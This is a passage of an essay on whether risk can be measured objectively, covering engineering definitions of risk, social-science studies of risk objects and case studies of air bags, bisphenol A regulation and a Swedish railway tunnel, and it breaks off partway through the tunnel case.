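# Can Risk Be Measured Objectively? Social-Science Studies of Risk Objects and the Measurement of AI Risk

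## What would it mean to measure a risk objectively?

In ordinary speech, risk is the possibility that something bad will happen. Risk researchers try to work out how large a risk is and what people should do about it. Their field has grown since the 1970s across engineering, toxicology, psychology, philosophy and sociology, and governments draw on it when they license nuclear reactors, restrict food additives and, more recently, regulate artificial intelligence (AI). For about four decades, researchers have disagreed over whether anyone can measure the size of a risk the way they measure a length or a dose.

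In a 2024 article on European AI law in the *Journal of Risk Research*, the sociologist Isabel Kusche wrote that "there is no objective way to assess and measure risks." She considers this an established insight and cites three studies that illustrate it, by Stephen Hilgartner (1992), by Åsa Boholm and Hervé Corvellec (2011) and by Mikkel Gabriel Christoffersen (2018). She thinks AI makes it especially clear, because European law now addresses risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Her statement (hereafter the impossibility claim) is very general, and she does not define "objective", so whether it is true depends largely on what she means by that word.

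### The engineers' definition

She is mostly rejecting a picture that comes from engineering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives several technical senses of the word. It can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer), the cause of that event (smoking), or the probability that it occurs. In many disciplines, though, the standard meaning is the expectation value, which is the probability of the event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. That usage entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear accidents.

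The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson quotes a typical example in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005). The worst reactor meltdown "normally considered" would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year, or one in a hundred million for each year that a reactor runs. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year, or one death for every 2,000 years of operation. Hansson says that psychologists who study public attitudes to risk routinely call this product the "objective risk" and compare it with the "subjective risk", which is how severe their subjects think the hazard is.

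Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two American risk consultants, thought the product was the wrong quantity. Consider an accident that kills one person and has a probability of one in 2,000 per year. Its expectation value is also 0.0005 deaths per year, yet hardly anyone would regard it as the same risk as the meltdown. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, therefore proposed that risk is probability *and* consequence, and not probability *times* consequence. On their account a risk analysis answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each scenario the analyst can think of gets one line in a table, and the risk is the whole table, a set of triplets:

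$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

Here $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage it would do. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting with the worst, produces a curve that gives the probability of at least each level of damage.

In a fuller version, Kaplan and Garrick distinguish two meanings of "probability". The first is how often the scenario would occur if people took the same course of action a great many times. The second is the analyst's confidence about that frequency. The fuller table replaces each single $p_i$ with a spread of confidence over possible frequencies, so uncertainty about the frequencies becomes part of the risk.

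They also answered critics of the Reactor Safety Study who said they worried less about the scenarios on the list than about the missing ones. They proposed adding a line for "other" scenarios and estimating its probability from the fact that none had happened so far. This is a neat solution, but the damage for that line is still hard to estimate.

TU Delft still teaches this definition in *Definition of Risk*, and *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) treats it as the traditional starting point for defining risk in safety-critical plants where an AI system advises human operators.

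The idea that risk can be measured objectively goes with a division of labour. Scientists do the risk assessment, estimating what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Politicians or officials, who answer to the public, then do the risk evaluation, judging whether the result is acceptable. The best-known American statement of this division is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which specialists call the Red Book. Congress had asked for a study to strengthen the "reliability and objectivity" of the science behind regulation, after disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) recounts that the committee's first recommendation was to keep a conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management, the American term for deciding what to do.

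Kaplan and Garrick kept acceptability out of the table because they thought no risk was acceptable in isolation. They argued that a rational person would take on a risk only in return for some benefit, and only if there were no safer way to get the same benefit. In their view, whether a risk is acceptable therefore depends on the available options and the costs and benefits of each.

If the division between risk assessment and risk management holds, value judgements can be confined to management and kept out of the measurement. Critics have long replied that assessors make value judgements within the assessment itself, where the people affected cannot challenge them. *Why separate risk assessors and risk managers?* (2010) tests this by comparing a risk assessment with a model case of good science, and concludes that both involve the same kind of values from outside science. If a pesticide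 assessment fails to be objective only in the way that good chemistry does, then the claim that risk cannot be measured objectively is true, but it is not a particular objection to risk assessment.

### Where the sociologists came in

Social scientists began to attack the engineers' picture in the early 1980s. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, and that its form of social life shapes which ones its members pick out. Wynne's *Public Perceptions of Risk* (1983) examined the dichotomy between "objective" and "perceived" risk.

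The sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. He argued that industrial societies had entered a new era in which their science and technology create global hazards that take more science to detect. He also claimed that risks and perceptions of risk are "one and the same". The risk scientist Terje Aven quotes this line in a University of Stavanger podcast (2025) and says it makes no sense. Niklas Luhmann, another German sociologist, approached risk through communication and asked whose decision people attribute a possible harm to.

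Historians have been more skeptical of the idea of a new era. Boudia and Jas (2007), in *Risk and Risk society in Historical Perspective*, object that Beck and his followers date the break to the early 1970s, roughly as far back as an adult can remember. Arguments about who is entitled to measure a danger are much older than the phrase "risk society". In the nineteenth century, courts and town councils were already asking chemists, doctors and engineers to judge dangerous trades, and chemists struggled to be accepted as food inspectors.

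Science and technology studies is the tradition that matters most for the impossibility claim. Researchers in this field, including Wynne, Hilgartner and Sheila Jasanoff, study how scientists and engineers produce their knowledge. They observe risk assessors at work, whereas earlier researchers mostly studied the worried public. Jasanoff concluded in 1999 that assessing risk is "necessarily a social and political exercise", even when the method is quantitative and looks purely technical.

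The two camps tried to write a book together in the Royal Society's *Risk Analysis, Perception and Management* (1992), which came from a study group of scientists, engineers and social scientists and is not an official report of the society. Engineers, statisticians and natural scientists wrote the first four chapters and separated objective risk from perceived risk. The social scientists took over in chapter five and began by declaring that this separation was "no longer a mainstream position", according to Times Higher Education's *Why talk of risk is full of hazards*. Adams (1997), in *Hard facts and erratic people*, attributed the failure to agree largely to confusion about different sorts of risk: those that people perceive directly, such as climbing a tree, those they know only through science, and those he called virtual.

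There was probably a second muddle, over the word "objective".

### Five meanings of "objective"

The philosopher Heather Douglas distinguishes eight senses of "objectivity" in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004) and argues that none of them reduces to another. Five meanings matter most for figures about risk. They overlap with her eight but do not match exactly.

A measure of risk could be objective in the sense of being true independently of any observer. Ordinary usage tends to support this sense. Someone who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain, but runs no risk of poisoning, because the species has no poison. Kaplan and Garrick argue instead that risk is relative to the observer. In their example, some people in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching into it was not risky, while anyone who knew about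 the snake would have said it was. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that "absolute risk", whenever someone tries to specify it, turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk.

Both stories contain a plain fact about a snake, but the probability of a bite is harder to call objective. Someone who knew every relevant fact about the mailbox, the snake and the man's hand would presumably say either that he will be bitten or that he won't, and would have little use for a figure like 30%. Intermediate probabilities usually reflect what somebody does and doesn't know. Heather Douglas leaves observer-independence off her list because she thinks humans have no way to check for it.

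An objective measurement of risk could mean one that is **free of value judgements**. Koskinen writes in *Values and Objectivity* that philosophers of science almost unanimously reject this ideal. Douglas distinguishes it from a more modest demand she calls detachment, which is that nobody should let a wish stand in for evidence. An engineer fails at detachment if she reports that a valve is sound because she wants the plant to open. If she counts deaths and leaves out lost working days, she makes a value judgement without falsifying anything. Kaplan and Garrick's own method requires such judgements. If one design causes more small accidents and another causes more large ones, their risk curves cross and neither is simply riskier. Someone has to decide how much worse a large accident is than a small one in order to rank them.

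In one sense, a risk measurement is objective if competent people, asked separately, get the same result. Such agreement has some value, but Douglas points out that a whole group can share an illusion, or share values that lead all its members to overlook the same thing. Kaplan and Garrick claim an idealised version of this objectivity, in which two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical risk curves, and in this sense they call risk "absolute" and "objective". Their 1981 paper, the classic technical statement of the engineers' picture, therefore defends objectivity as agreement, but no longer as independence from the observer. The condition of identical evidence is hard to meet because it covers everything the two people know, and no two actual assessors have the same background knowledge.

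A measurement can be objective in the sense that it is **produced by fixed rules**. A multiple-choice test is objective in this way because anyone with the answer key will arrive at the same score. The rules prevent favouritism and whim, but they still reflect the values of whoever chose what to count and where to set the pass mark. Because the rules force scorers to agree, their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among people who were free to differ.

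A risk measurement could be called objective if later events bear it out. About a tenth of the events to which an assessor gives a probability of 10% should happen. This match between stated probabilities and outcomes is called calibration, and it is perhaps the meaning of objectivity that matters most to someone who has to act on a figure. Checking it takes a long record. If a meltdown had a probability of 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year, 500 reactors running continuously would have one on average every 200,000 years, so nobody could confirm that figure by waiting.

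### One figure, five tests

Commercial flying is among the most favourable cases for measuring risk. Aven puts the typical rate in recent years at roughly 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights, based on very large amounts of data. The rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of flights, so two people with the same records will get the same answer. One year's rate is also a decent guide to the next, as long as aircraft, crews and maintenance stay much the same.

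The same figure also reflects value judgements. It counts deaths but not injuries, and it divides by flights rather than by kilometres or hours. If a 500-kilometre route and a 10,000-kilometre route both have 0.2 deaths per million flights, the short route has 0.4 deaths per billion kilometres flown and the long one has 0.02, a twentyfold difference. Nobody can tell from accident records which denominator is right. A traveller choosing between a plane and a car for one journey has reason to prefer kilometres, while an airport that wants to know how many crashes to prepare for has reason to prefer flights.

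The figure also depends on what the observer knows. A mechanic who has just seen a crack in the wing of one aircraft would be foolish to apply the general rate to it. Aven makes the related point that even with this much data, someone has to judge that the data are relevant and the evidence strong.

It is also easy to follow the rule and get a useless number. A new type of aircraft that has made ten safe flights has a recorded death rate of zero. Everyone who applies the rule will get that figure, but it is not a sensible estimate of the aircraft's risk.

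### A strong and a weak reading

The claim that risk cannot be measured objectively can therefore mean at least two things. The strong reading is that no risk figure is objective in any sense. The weak reading is that every risk figure depends on some choices that evidence cannot settle.

Taken literally, Kusche's wording states the strong reading, and the death rate for flying seems to be a counterexample. People calculate it by a fixed rule, different people get the same result, and it predicts fairly well. A defender of the strong reading could reply that these properties don't make the rate "objective", but then the dispute would be about what that word means.

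The weak reading is much easier to defend, and people well outside sociology accept something close to it. Aven says that measurements of risk are not objective, although he insists that risk is different from the perception of risk. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, argues that risk is laden with facts and values. He therefore rejects both the view that physical facts alone determine a risk and the view that risk is a social construction independent of those facts. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, grants that every description of a risk involves value judgements but would still keep objectivity as an ideal.

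The weak reading is widely accepted, and its practical importance depends on how much the unsettled choices change the result. A regulator can ignore choices that shift a figure by a few per cent. But if they shift it twentyfold, or decide whether a hazard appears in the table at all, whoever makes them has determined much of the result before any data come in. The work Kusche cites is about these larger choices: what counts as the threat, what counts as worth protecting, and what links the two.

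## How does something become a risk object?

Hilgartner's 1992 chapter, *The Social Construction of Risk Objects*, defines a risk object as something that somebody has identified as the source of a possible harm. It can be a thing, an activity or a person, so a chemical, a driver and an AI system can all qualify. Hilgartner argues that an object has this status only because people give it, and that other people often try to take it away.

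### Defining the object and linking it to harm

In *Organizations, Risk Translation and the Ecology of Risks*, the management scholars Cynthia Hardy and Steve Maguire (2020) quote Hilgartner's three elements of a risk: an object "deemed to 'pose' the risk", a "putative harm", and a link "alleging some form of causation" between them. The words "putative" and "alleging" leave open whether the object would cause the harm.

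Anyone who wants others to recognise a risk must therefore define the object, by picking it out from its surroundings, and link it to the harm. The first step is easy to overlook. Suppose a man falls asleep on his sofa with a lit cigarette and dies in the fire. The risk object could be the cigarette, the foam in the sofa, the man's drinking or the lack of a smoke alarm. A laboratory can measure how fast the foam burns, which is evidence for a link between foam and death, but somebody has already decided to test the foam rather than the cigarette. Kaplan and Garrick's table of scenarios starts after such decisions have been made, whereas Hilgartner asks how a scenario gets into the table.

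Hilgartner thinks of risk objects as parts of networks that contain both people and things. Road traffic, for example, includes drivers, brakes, guard rails, insurers, traffic courts and speed limits. When somebody gets hurt, several parts of the network have usually contributed, and an advocate can pick out any of them. In the slides for a later talk, *The Politics of Risk*, he describes a continuing struggle between "emplacing" and "displacing" definitions of risk. People emplace a definition by claiming or showing that a risk exists and matters, or by arguing that the controls on it are inadequate. They displace it by denying or disproving the risk, or by introducing controls that pass as adequate.

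So a factory owner could displace a saw that an inspector considers dangerous either by persuading the inspector that it is safe or by fitting a guard. Both would get the saw off the inspector's list, but if the saw really is dangerous, only the guard would prevent injuries.

Hilgartner thought the choice of definition had political consequences. In another passage that Hardy and Maguire quote, he writes that changing the definition can shift responsibility for a risk from one group to another, change who makes the decision, and settle who may act and who must. This happens because a definition identifies a cause, and different people can address different causes. If the foam killed the man on the sofa, furniture makers have to change their products and a regulator gains a reason to inspect them, whereas if his drinking did, they can carry on as before. In his slides, Hilgartner applies the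 same reasoning to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, and denies that any disaster is simply natural. Nobody is to blame for the flood if the storm is the risk object, but if the levees are, the people who designed and maintained them have to answer for it.

Hilgartner focuses on the object and its link to the harm. Later sociologists asked how people decide what is worth protecting.

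### The driver, the road and the car

A National Academies study of safety information for American car buyers describes crashes as the result of driver behaviour, the driving environment and vehicle design acting together. On this account, every crash has at least three possible risk objects, and Americans have treated each of the three as the risk object at some point.

In the 1950s and 1960s, the usual risk object in car crashes was the careless driver. Kelley (2004) recounts that driver education was a mainstay of injury control from the early 1950s until 1968, when Daniel Patrick Moynihan questioned it in a report for the federal health department. Researchers first evaluated the courses systematically in the 1970s and found that high-school driver education did not reduce collisions. Kelley adds that the real purpose of the courses was to sell more cars by lowering the age at which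 people started driving. The studies are stronger evidence against driver education than against treating careless drivers as the risk object, since careless drivers may well cause most crashes even if lessons don't make them careful.

A road engineer in a Transportation Research Board volume on traffic law wanted to change the road instead. Drivers were killing one person about every 18 million miles, and few people wore seat belts. The engineer argued that builders can't protect people in moving traffic as well as they can protect soldiers in a trench from artillery shells, and therefore proposed removing roadside obstacles and oncoming traffic.

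Driver education and clear roadsides both belong to what safety specialists call crash avoidance. The rival approach, crashworthiness, assumes that crashes will happen and holds that the car should protect the people inside. It relies on the idea of a "second collision", which Hoenig explains in *Resolution of "Crashworthiness" Design Claims*. The car hits a tree, and a fraction of a second later the passenger hits the inside of the car. Describing crashes this way turned the dashboard and the steering column into risk objects.

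The best-known advocate of this view was the lawyer Ralph Nader, who attacked the car industry in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Hilgartner's slides list some of the varied risk objects that Nader proposed, none of which is the driver: the second collision, the Corvair (a compact Chevrolet), its built-in oversteer, irresponsible corporate officials and inadequate regulations.

Lawyers who opposed crashworthiness tried again to displace the car as a risk object. Hoenig and Werber, in *Automobile "Crashworthiness"*, called it an "untenable doctrine", reported that courts were increasingly rejecting it, and suspected that the lawyers who promoted it were after a vast new source of fees. The opponents lost, and according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), people have been able to sue carmakers since the early 1970s for the additional injury that a defect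 causes in a collision. If a driver carelessly hits a tree, and a badly designed steering column turns a broken arm into a crushed chest, the manufacturer may be liable for the chest injury but not for the broken arm. The courts thus divided the harm between two risk objects, the driver and the car.

In *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004), the historian Jameson Wetmore found that some safety advocates in this debate promoted technical devices because they considered them "more obedient and reliable than the American public". Other organisations resisted, because a device that takes over a duty from the driver also changes the duties of everyone else involved. His later article, whose abstract appears on the Legal History Blog (2015), covers the proposals of the 1970s, including air bags, compulsory seat-belt laws and ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting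 until its occupants have buckled up. These proposals divide the work differently. A belt law requires the occupant to buckle up and the police to check. With an interlock, the occupant must still buckle up but the car does the checking, while an air bag, at least in theory, requires nothing from the occupant.

Wetmore concludes that whoever controlled the precise definition of risk had the advantage in deciding both the solution and who was responsible for it. The definition and the solution clearly went together, but a preferred solution could also have shaped the definition. Politicians who already wanted to regulate carmakers, for example, would have found it convenient to say that cars were the danger.

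### The air bag

Air bags are a good test of Hilgartner's ideas because they began as a control on one risk object and became a risk object themselves. Mudgett writes that carmakers introduced them in the early 1970s to protect people who forgot to wear their seat belts, and that many at first saw them as a replacement for belts. Congress later required them in new passenger vehicles.

*Monitoring Air Bag Performance* (Wetmore, 2005) describes what happened once millions of cars had air bags. Engineers had expected trouble because a bag has to inflate forcefully, in about 25 milliseconds, and they couldn't know whether people would be wearing seat belts or how close they would be sitting. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, estimated that air bags injured 25,000 people between 1988 and 1991. About 96% of these injuries were minor, mostly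 burns and grazes, and manufacturers reduced them by moving the gas vents and tethering the fabric. Then, in a 1991 test in Ohio, an air bag threw a rear-facing infant seat into the back of the car.

The carmakers' association asked NHTSA in February 1992 to require a warning label in every car. The agency was afraid of alarming people, so it drafted a list of instructions: wear a belt, don't put a rear-facing child seat in the front, don't sit unnecessarily close to the air bag. The three big American carmakers wanted to warn that an air bag inflates "faster than you can blink your eyes" and can seriously injure anyone who is too close. Their wording made the air bag the risk object, whereas the agency's draft had made it the occupants' behaviour. According to Wetmore, the carmakers wanted people to understand why the instructions mattered. They may also have been thinking of lawsuits, since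 American law lets injured people sue a manufacturer for failing to warn them. NHTSA kept its own text and put a heading about serious injury above it.

By November 1996, NHTSA had attributed 20 adult and 30 child deaths to air bags. Ellison and Wellner (2013), in *Air Bags, Safety, and Social Experiments*, note that the early victims were all in low-speed collisions. In the spring of 1997, safety researchers found that air bags had killed 3.5 children for every child they had saved.

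Yet across all road users, air bags appeared to save far more lives than they took. Mudgett gives thirty lives saved for each one lost, and Lomasky (1997), in *Sudden Impact*, gives about two dozen. Even Evans (2004), in *The dramatic failure of US safety policy*, credits them with cutting total American road deaths by almost 5% in 2003 (a 10% lower risk of death for the 47% of road users who had them). These figures are consistent with the one for children because the ratio depends on whose deaths are counted, much as the death rate for flying depends on whether one divides by flights or by kilometres.

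Lomasky accepted that air bags save far more people than they kill, but he still objected to requiring them. The victims were mostly children, old or frail people and short drivers, so he argued that the law knowingly made one identifiable group safer by endangering another. For him, the risk object was the mandate. Better air bags would weaken his objection, but so would letting people choose whether to have them.

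The safety agencies and manufacturers mostly returned to trying to change how occupants behaved. They told motorists to restrain everyone in the car, put all children up to twelve in the back, and keep at least ten inches between themselves and the air bag. Air bags were supposed to protect people who didn't wear seat belts, but their safety now depended on people wearing them. Belt use rose from 60% at the start of 1996 to 70% at the end of 1998, and annual deaths from air bags fell from 43 in 1997 to 11 in 2000, although there were many more air bags on the road.

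Engineers also found a largely overlooked cause, which was that they had designed the bags mainly to do well in NHTSA's own safety rating. The rating favoured fast, powerful bags because it used high-speed crashes and dummies the size of adult men. NHTSA relaxed some of its rules, and manufacturers made some bags less forceful. Wetmore reports that most experts still credited motorists with the fall in deaths, because few cars had the new bags yet.

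The airbag, the child's seat position and the government's crash test can all be causes of the same death, in the ordinary sense that the child would have lived if any one of them had been different. Someone who names one cause is therefore not necessarily denying the others. Evidence about how many lives each change would save, and at what cost, can help people choose between them, but it can't settle whether parents or manufacturers ought to pay.

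### Bisphenol A in Canada and Australia

Scientists disagreed about whether bisphenol A (BPA) did any harm, whereas investigators could usually tell when an air bag had killed someone. BPA is a synthetic chemical in hard plastic bottles and the linings of food cans. In 1993 scientists classed it as a possible endocrine disruptor, meaning that it might interfere with the hormones of people and animals. Toxicologists normally assume that a larger dose does more harm, but some endocrinologists, who study hormones, reported that BPA had effects at very low doses and argued that the standard toxicity tests were too insensitive to find them.

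Maguire and Hardy (2013), in *Organizing Processes and the Construction of Risk*, compared how Canadian regulators handled BPA and a chemical with more familiar risks, focusing on 2006 to 2009. They sorted the regulators' practices into "normalizing" and "problematizing". Hardy and Maguire explain in *Organizing Risk* (2016) that officials normalize a risk when they apply accepted models and past findings to it. They problematize it when they ask whether past knowledge fits the case, and whether the usual experts are the only people who should judge it.

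The 2020 study looked beyond one country's regulators to see how other organisations responded. It covered 1993 to 2013 and added Australia, which has a similarly centralised system for managing chemicals. Hardy and Maguire collected scientific articles, news reports and documents published by regulators, manufacturers, retailers and campaign groups. In 2011 and 2012 they also interviewed scientists and people from each type of organisation, for 30 to 90 minutes each. They then coded each organisation's actions by whether they strengthened or weakened the idea that BPA was risky. For example, taking a bottle off the shelves strengthened the idea, while promoting standard tests weakened it because those tests usually found nothing.

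Their main finding is what they call risk translation. An organisation that can't tell whether BPA is dangerous may still be able to tell that it could lose customers or face new regulations. So it turns a question it can't answer into a risk it knows how to manage. In the process it often picks a different risk object:

| Group | What it saw as the threat | What it did | Effect on the idea that BPA is risky |
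|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologists | Endocrinologists' unvalidated methods | Ran studies with standard protocols | Weakened |
| Endocrinologists | Toxicologists' outdated methods | Developed ways to detect low-dose effects | Strengthened |
| Chemical manufacturers | Governments that might regulate BPA | Funded research and defended standard methods | Weakened |
| Retailers | Products that might set off a consumer backlash | Withdrew them and sold "BPA-free" goods | Strengthened |
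| Campaign groups | Products their supporters expected them to oppose | Tested bottles and lobbied for bans | Strengthened |
| Canadian regulators | Their own existing procedures | Fast-tracked BPA and changed how they assessed it | Strengthened |
| Australian regulators | Changes to procedures under political pressure | Kept their procedures | Weakened |

The Canadian and Australian regulators had similar jobs but worried about opposite threats. The Canadians thought their system was too slow for chemicals like BPA. They had risk assessors and risk managers make decisions jointly, although the Red Book had warned against mixing the two roles. They concluded in 2008 that BPA was toxic, and in 2010 Canada banned baby bottles that contained it. The Australians worried that media stories would drive regulation. They kept assessment and management strictly apart, used the traditional methods,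 and found no detectable risk to infants.

Several large Australian retailers phased out the bottles anyway, under a voluntary agreement they signed in 2010 because customers were worried. In Canada, the outdoor retailer Mountain Equipment Co-op stopped selling BPA bottles in December 2007, four months before the government published its draft conclusion.

Hardy and Maguire call this pattern an "ecology of risks", in which one organisation's response makes another's problem worse. After Canadian regulators listed BPA as toxic, shops that still sold products containing it risked their reputations. Canadian campaigners made their Australian counterparts look less effective, and one Australian campaigner admitted that they had probably made progress on BPA only because some Canadians came over. Hardy and Maguire found no organised coalition behind these events. By 2013, the European Union, the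 United States, China and several other countries had banned BPA in baby bottles.

Even in Canada, the authorities' decision about BPA was not very clear. Edge and Eyles (2013), in *Message in a bottle*, record that the government went ahead despite objections from industry, some scientists and policy makers elsewhere about the weight of the evidence. FoodNavigator-USA's *Canada No regulatory follow through on bisphenol A risks confusing consumers* (2011) reported that Health Canada listed BPA as toxic while maintaining that it was safe at current exposure levels. These positions are compatible if "toxic" is a legal category that allows the government to act and "safe" describes the doses people get, but parents buying products could hardly be expected to know that.

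How broadly regulators defined the risk object also mattered. A Canadian textbook from Macmillan describes how manufacturers replaced BPA in many products with bisphenol S, a very similar compound. Early research suggested that bisphenol S might mimic oestrogen more strongly than BPA and break down more slowly. If regulators had defined the risk object as the whole family of bisphenols, a bottle containing bisphenol S would not have counted as an improvement.

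Hardy and Maguire go further and argue that organisations act on the risks they translate rather than on interests they already had. The regulators' behaviour is decent evidence for this, but the manufacturers' is much weaker evidence, since a company that makes BPA has an obvious interest in continuing to sell it. Hardy and Maguire reply that the manufacturers might have behaved differently if they had worried about their reputations instead of regulation. This is possible, but the study doesn't test it.

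### When the risk object is a person

Unlike bottles and air bags, people who become risk objects can dispute the label. Kendra (2007), in *The Reconstitution of Risk Objects*, studied merchant mariners under Crew Endurance Management, a programme meant to make American shipping safer and more efficient by managing fatigue. Kendra argues that the programme relied on a language of choice and self-discipline, which turned risk into a moral matter. In that language, exhausted sailors are the problem because they have made bad choices about rest.

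He also argues that this worked because some kinds of expertise carry more weight than others, and the programme undermined the mariners' kind. As an example of such expertise, Hardy and Maguire cite research in *Organizing Risk* on coal miners who judge danger by ear. The miners use popping sounds to gauge methane pressure and recognise from bumps that a pillar is giving way. People who write safety plans in an office can easily leave this knowledge out.

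According to Kendra, mariners can resist by appealing to concerns at other levels of society, which changes the scale at which people think about the risk. A sailor who complains of being tired invites advice about sleep. If the sailor instead points out that the company has cut its crews, and that an exhausted crew might run a tanker aground near a town, the sailor proposes a different risk object and gives the town a reason to care. (The tanker is an illustration, not one of Kendra's cases.) Kendra still expected the pressure on workers to grow. If a mariner's personal choices count as safety matters, the workplace extends into hours that used to be the mariner's own.

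### What case studies leave open

These studies document well how people define risks, including what alternative definitions existed, who argued for them, and who had to do what once one was adopted. They are poor evidence about whether the adopted definition was correct.

Hardy and Maguire treat accepted and rejected claims alike, leaving the truth of a claim out of the explanation. This is sensible if the aim is to understand how a claim came to be accepted, but the method can't be used to show that the claim's truth made no difference. If organisations had done and written exactly the same things about BPA between 1993 and 2013, the method would have produced the same paper whether or not BPA harms infants at the doses they get from bottles.

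In one example from Hardy and Maguire's own data, the biologist Frederick vom Saal kept a tally of about 130 papers on low doses of BPA. More than 90% of the government-funded studies reported adverse effects, and none of the 11 industry-backed studies did. Hardy and Maguire treat publicising this tally as a move by endocrinologists against their rivals. But it also gives anyone who wants to know whether BPA is harmful a reason to look closely at how each group ran its experiments.

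A collection of case studies also can't show how often the choice of risk object is really open, because researchers are drawn to disputes in which the definitions are still unsettled. They rarely study settled cases, such as why everyone thinks cyanide is dangerous. Hardy and Maguire describe BPA as an "extreme" case and acknowledge that they studied a chemical that did become a risk object. As a contrast, they mention genetically modified crops, for which approvals grew despite similar uncertainty.

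Carolan, a sociologist sympathetic to this tradition, grants that risky objects "really do exist". High doses of radiation alter genes, and the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people. He adds that such objects mean nothing to people until they become part of social networks. Both points can be true, which raises the question of how to tell a well-founded definition from one that merely caught on.

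People can sometimes test a suspected cause by changing it and counting the harms that follow. Deaths from air bags fell by about three quarters after motorists moved their children and changed how they sat, which is fairly strong evidence that seating position was part of the cause. Lessons for young drivers failed a similar test. The effect of taking BPA out of baby bottles is much harder to test this way, because hormonal harms could take decades to appear and would have many other possible causes.

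## Can the same thing be both the threat and the thing threatened?

In *A relational theory of risk*, Boholm and Corvellec (2011) extended Hilgartner's account of risk objects to include the things that people think those objects threaten. In their theory, a relationship of risk exists when someone believes that one thing (the risk object) threatens another thing that they value (the object at risk).

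Replacing the harm with the thing harmed matters more than it seems to. Suppose the groundwater under a hill falls by two metres. A farmer with a shallow well may lose her water supply, while a neighbour with a flooded cellar benefits. A hydrologist can measure the drop, but calling it a harm requires saying what it harms. In Kaplan and Garrick's table of scenarios, this choice is implicit in the damage column. Two people could agree on a scenario and its probability but enter different damage because they are counting losses to different things.

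Almost anything can be an object at risk. Boholm and Corvellec (2015), in *The role of valuation practices for risk identification*, mention life, nature, principles, money, companies and chief executives. Somebody thinks each of these has worth and deserves protection.

Dogs are one of their examples of a risk object. Most dogs do nothing dangerous most of the time, so anyone who calls a dog dangerous is emphasising its teeth and temper and playing down other traits, such as the company it provides for an old man. The same dog becomes an object at risk when its owner worries about traffic, or about a law that would let the police destroy it. The dog can reasonably be seen as both a threat and something under threat.

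### Three conditions

Not every pairing of a feared thing with a valued thing is a relationship of risk. First, the relationship has to be contingent, meaning the harm would occur only under certain circumstances. A dog behind a high fence threatens a passing child only if someone leaves the gate open.

The relationship also has to be causal, so it isn't enough that two things are close together or resemble each other. In Boholm and Corvellec's example, a company considers a new law a risk, and someone has to show how the law would damage its business. People argue for such links with laboratory tests, probabilistic models, conjectures and stories. Because the link is causal, scientists have a privileged position in public decisions about risk.

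The third condition links the relationship to action. Calling something a risk suggests that somebody could do something about it, such as mending the fence or muzzling the dog.

Boholm and Corvellec also say that nature and evidence constrain how people construct risks. However much a man values his lawn, a lunar eclipse won't threaten it. This constraint applies mostly to the causal link. Evidence can show that eclipses don't kill grass, but not that he values his lawn too much.

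The reference to value is not new in itself. Boholm and Corvellec themselves quote Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, who define risk by its consequences for "something that humans value". The relational theory's more distinctive contribution is to ask who does the valuing, and to allow that two groups may put the same thing in opposite roles. (Christoffersen's *Risk, Danger, and Trust* later amended the theory, partly to separate relationships that are dangerous from those that are risky.)

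### The tunnel through Hallandsås

The theory's main case is a railway tunnel in south-western Sweden. Trains between Gothenburg and Malmö used to climb over a ridge called Hallandsås on a steep single track. In 1991 the government told the National Rail Administration to build two parallel tunnels, each 8.6 kilometres long, through the ridge.

*The Hallandsås railway tunnel project* (Päiviö and Wallentinus, 2001) traces the project's first decade. The ridge is fractured granite, partly turned to clay, and holds far more water than most Swedish bedrock. This water makes the area good for growing vegetables, and farmers also irrigate with it. But water-filled cracks are a serious problem for a tunnel builder, and the builders called the ridge "bad rock" in their reports.

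The planners had noticed the water but mostly regarded it as a technical problem they could solve. In 1975, after studying maps and visiting the site, the state railways' geologists judged that a tunnel was possible. A 1985 study by the county authorities found no significant problems with water. The only environmental losses it listed were that an old elm forest would have to be removed and that passengers would miss some beautiful scenery. When the Rail Administration commissioned a geological study in 1989, it had already settled on a route near the village of Båstad, where the rock was especially fractured.

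An environmental assessment followed in 1990. It covered noise and vibration thoroughly, with calculations, tables and maps, and said that lining the tunnel walls would deal with the groundwater. It did not mention that the law protected the ridge as an area of national interest.

The Rail Administration needed a court's permission to lower the groundwater. In 1992 it presented a mathematical model in which lining cut the leakage to 3.5 litres per second per kilometre of tunnel. The court doubted the model but allowed up to 33 litres per second for the two tunnels together. Päiviö and Wallentinus say the model described an ideal case and was not a realistic estimate.

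The digging went badly from the start. The Rail Administration accepted the cheapest of ten bids, against the advice of its own consultant. The contractor promised to bore 100 metres a week, but its machine got stuck in clay after 17 metres. The contractor withdrew in 1995, and the construction company Skanska took over with drills and explosives.

To make up time, the Rail Administration wanted to dig an access tunnel down from the top of the ridge, so that crews could work at four rock faces at once. Båstad's municipal council called this unacceptable in 1994. It later agreed in exchange for 100 million kronor for local roads, partly because it feared the government would approve the access tunnel anyway and leave the council with no influence.

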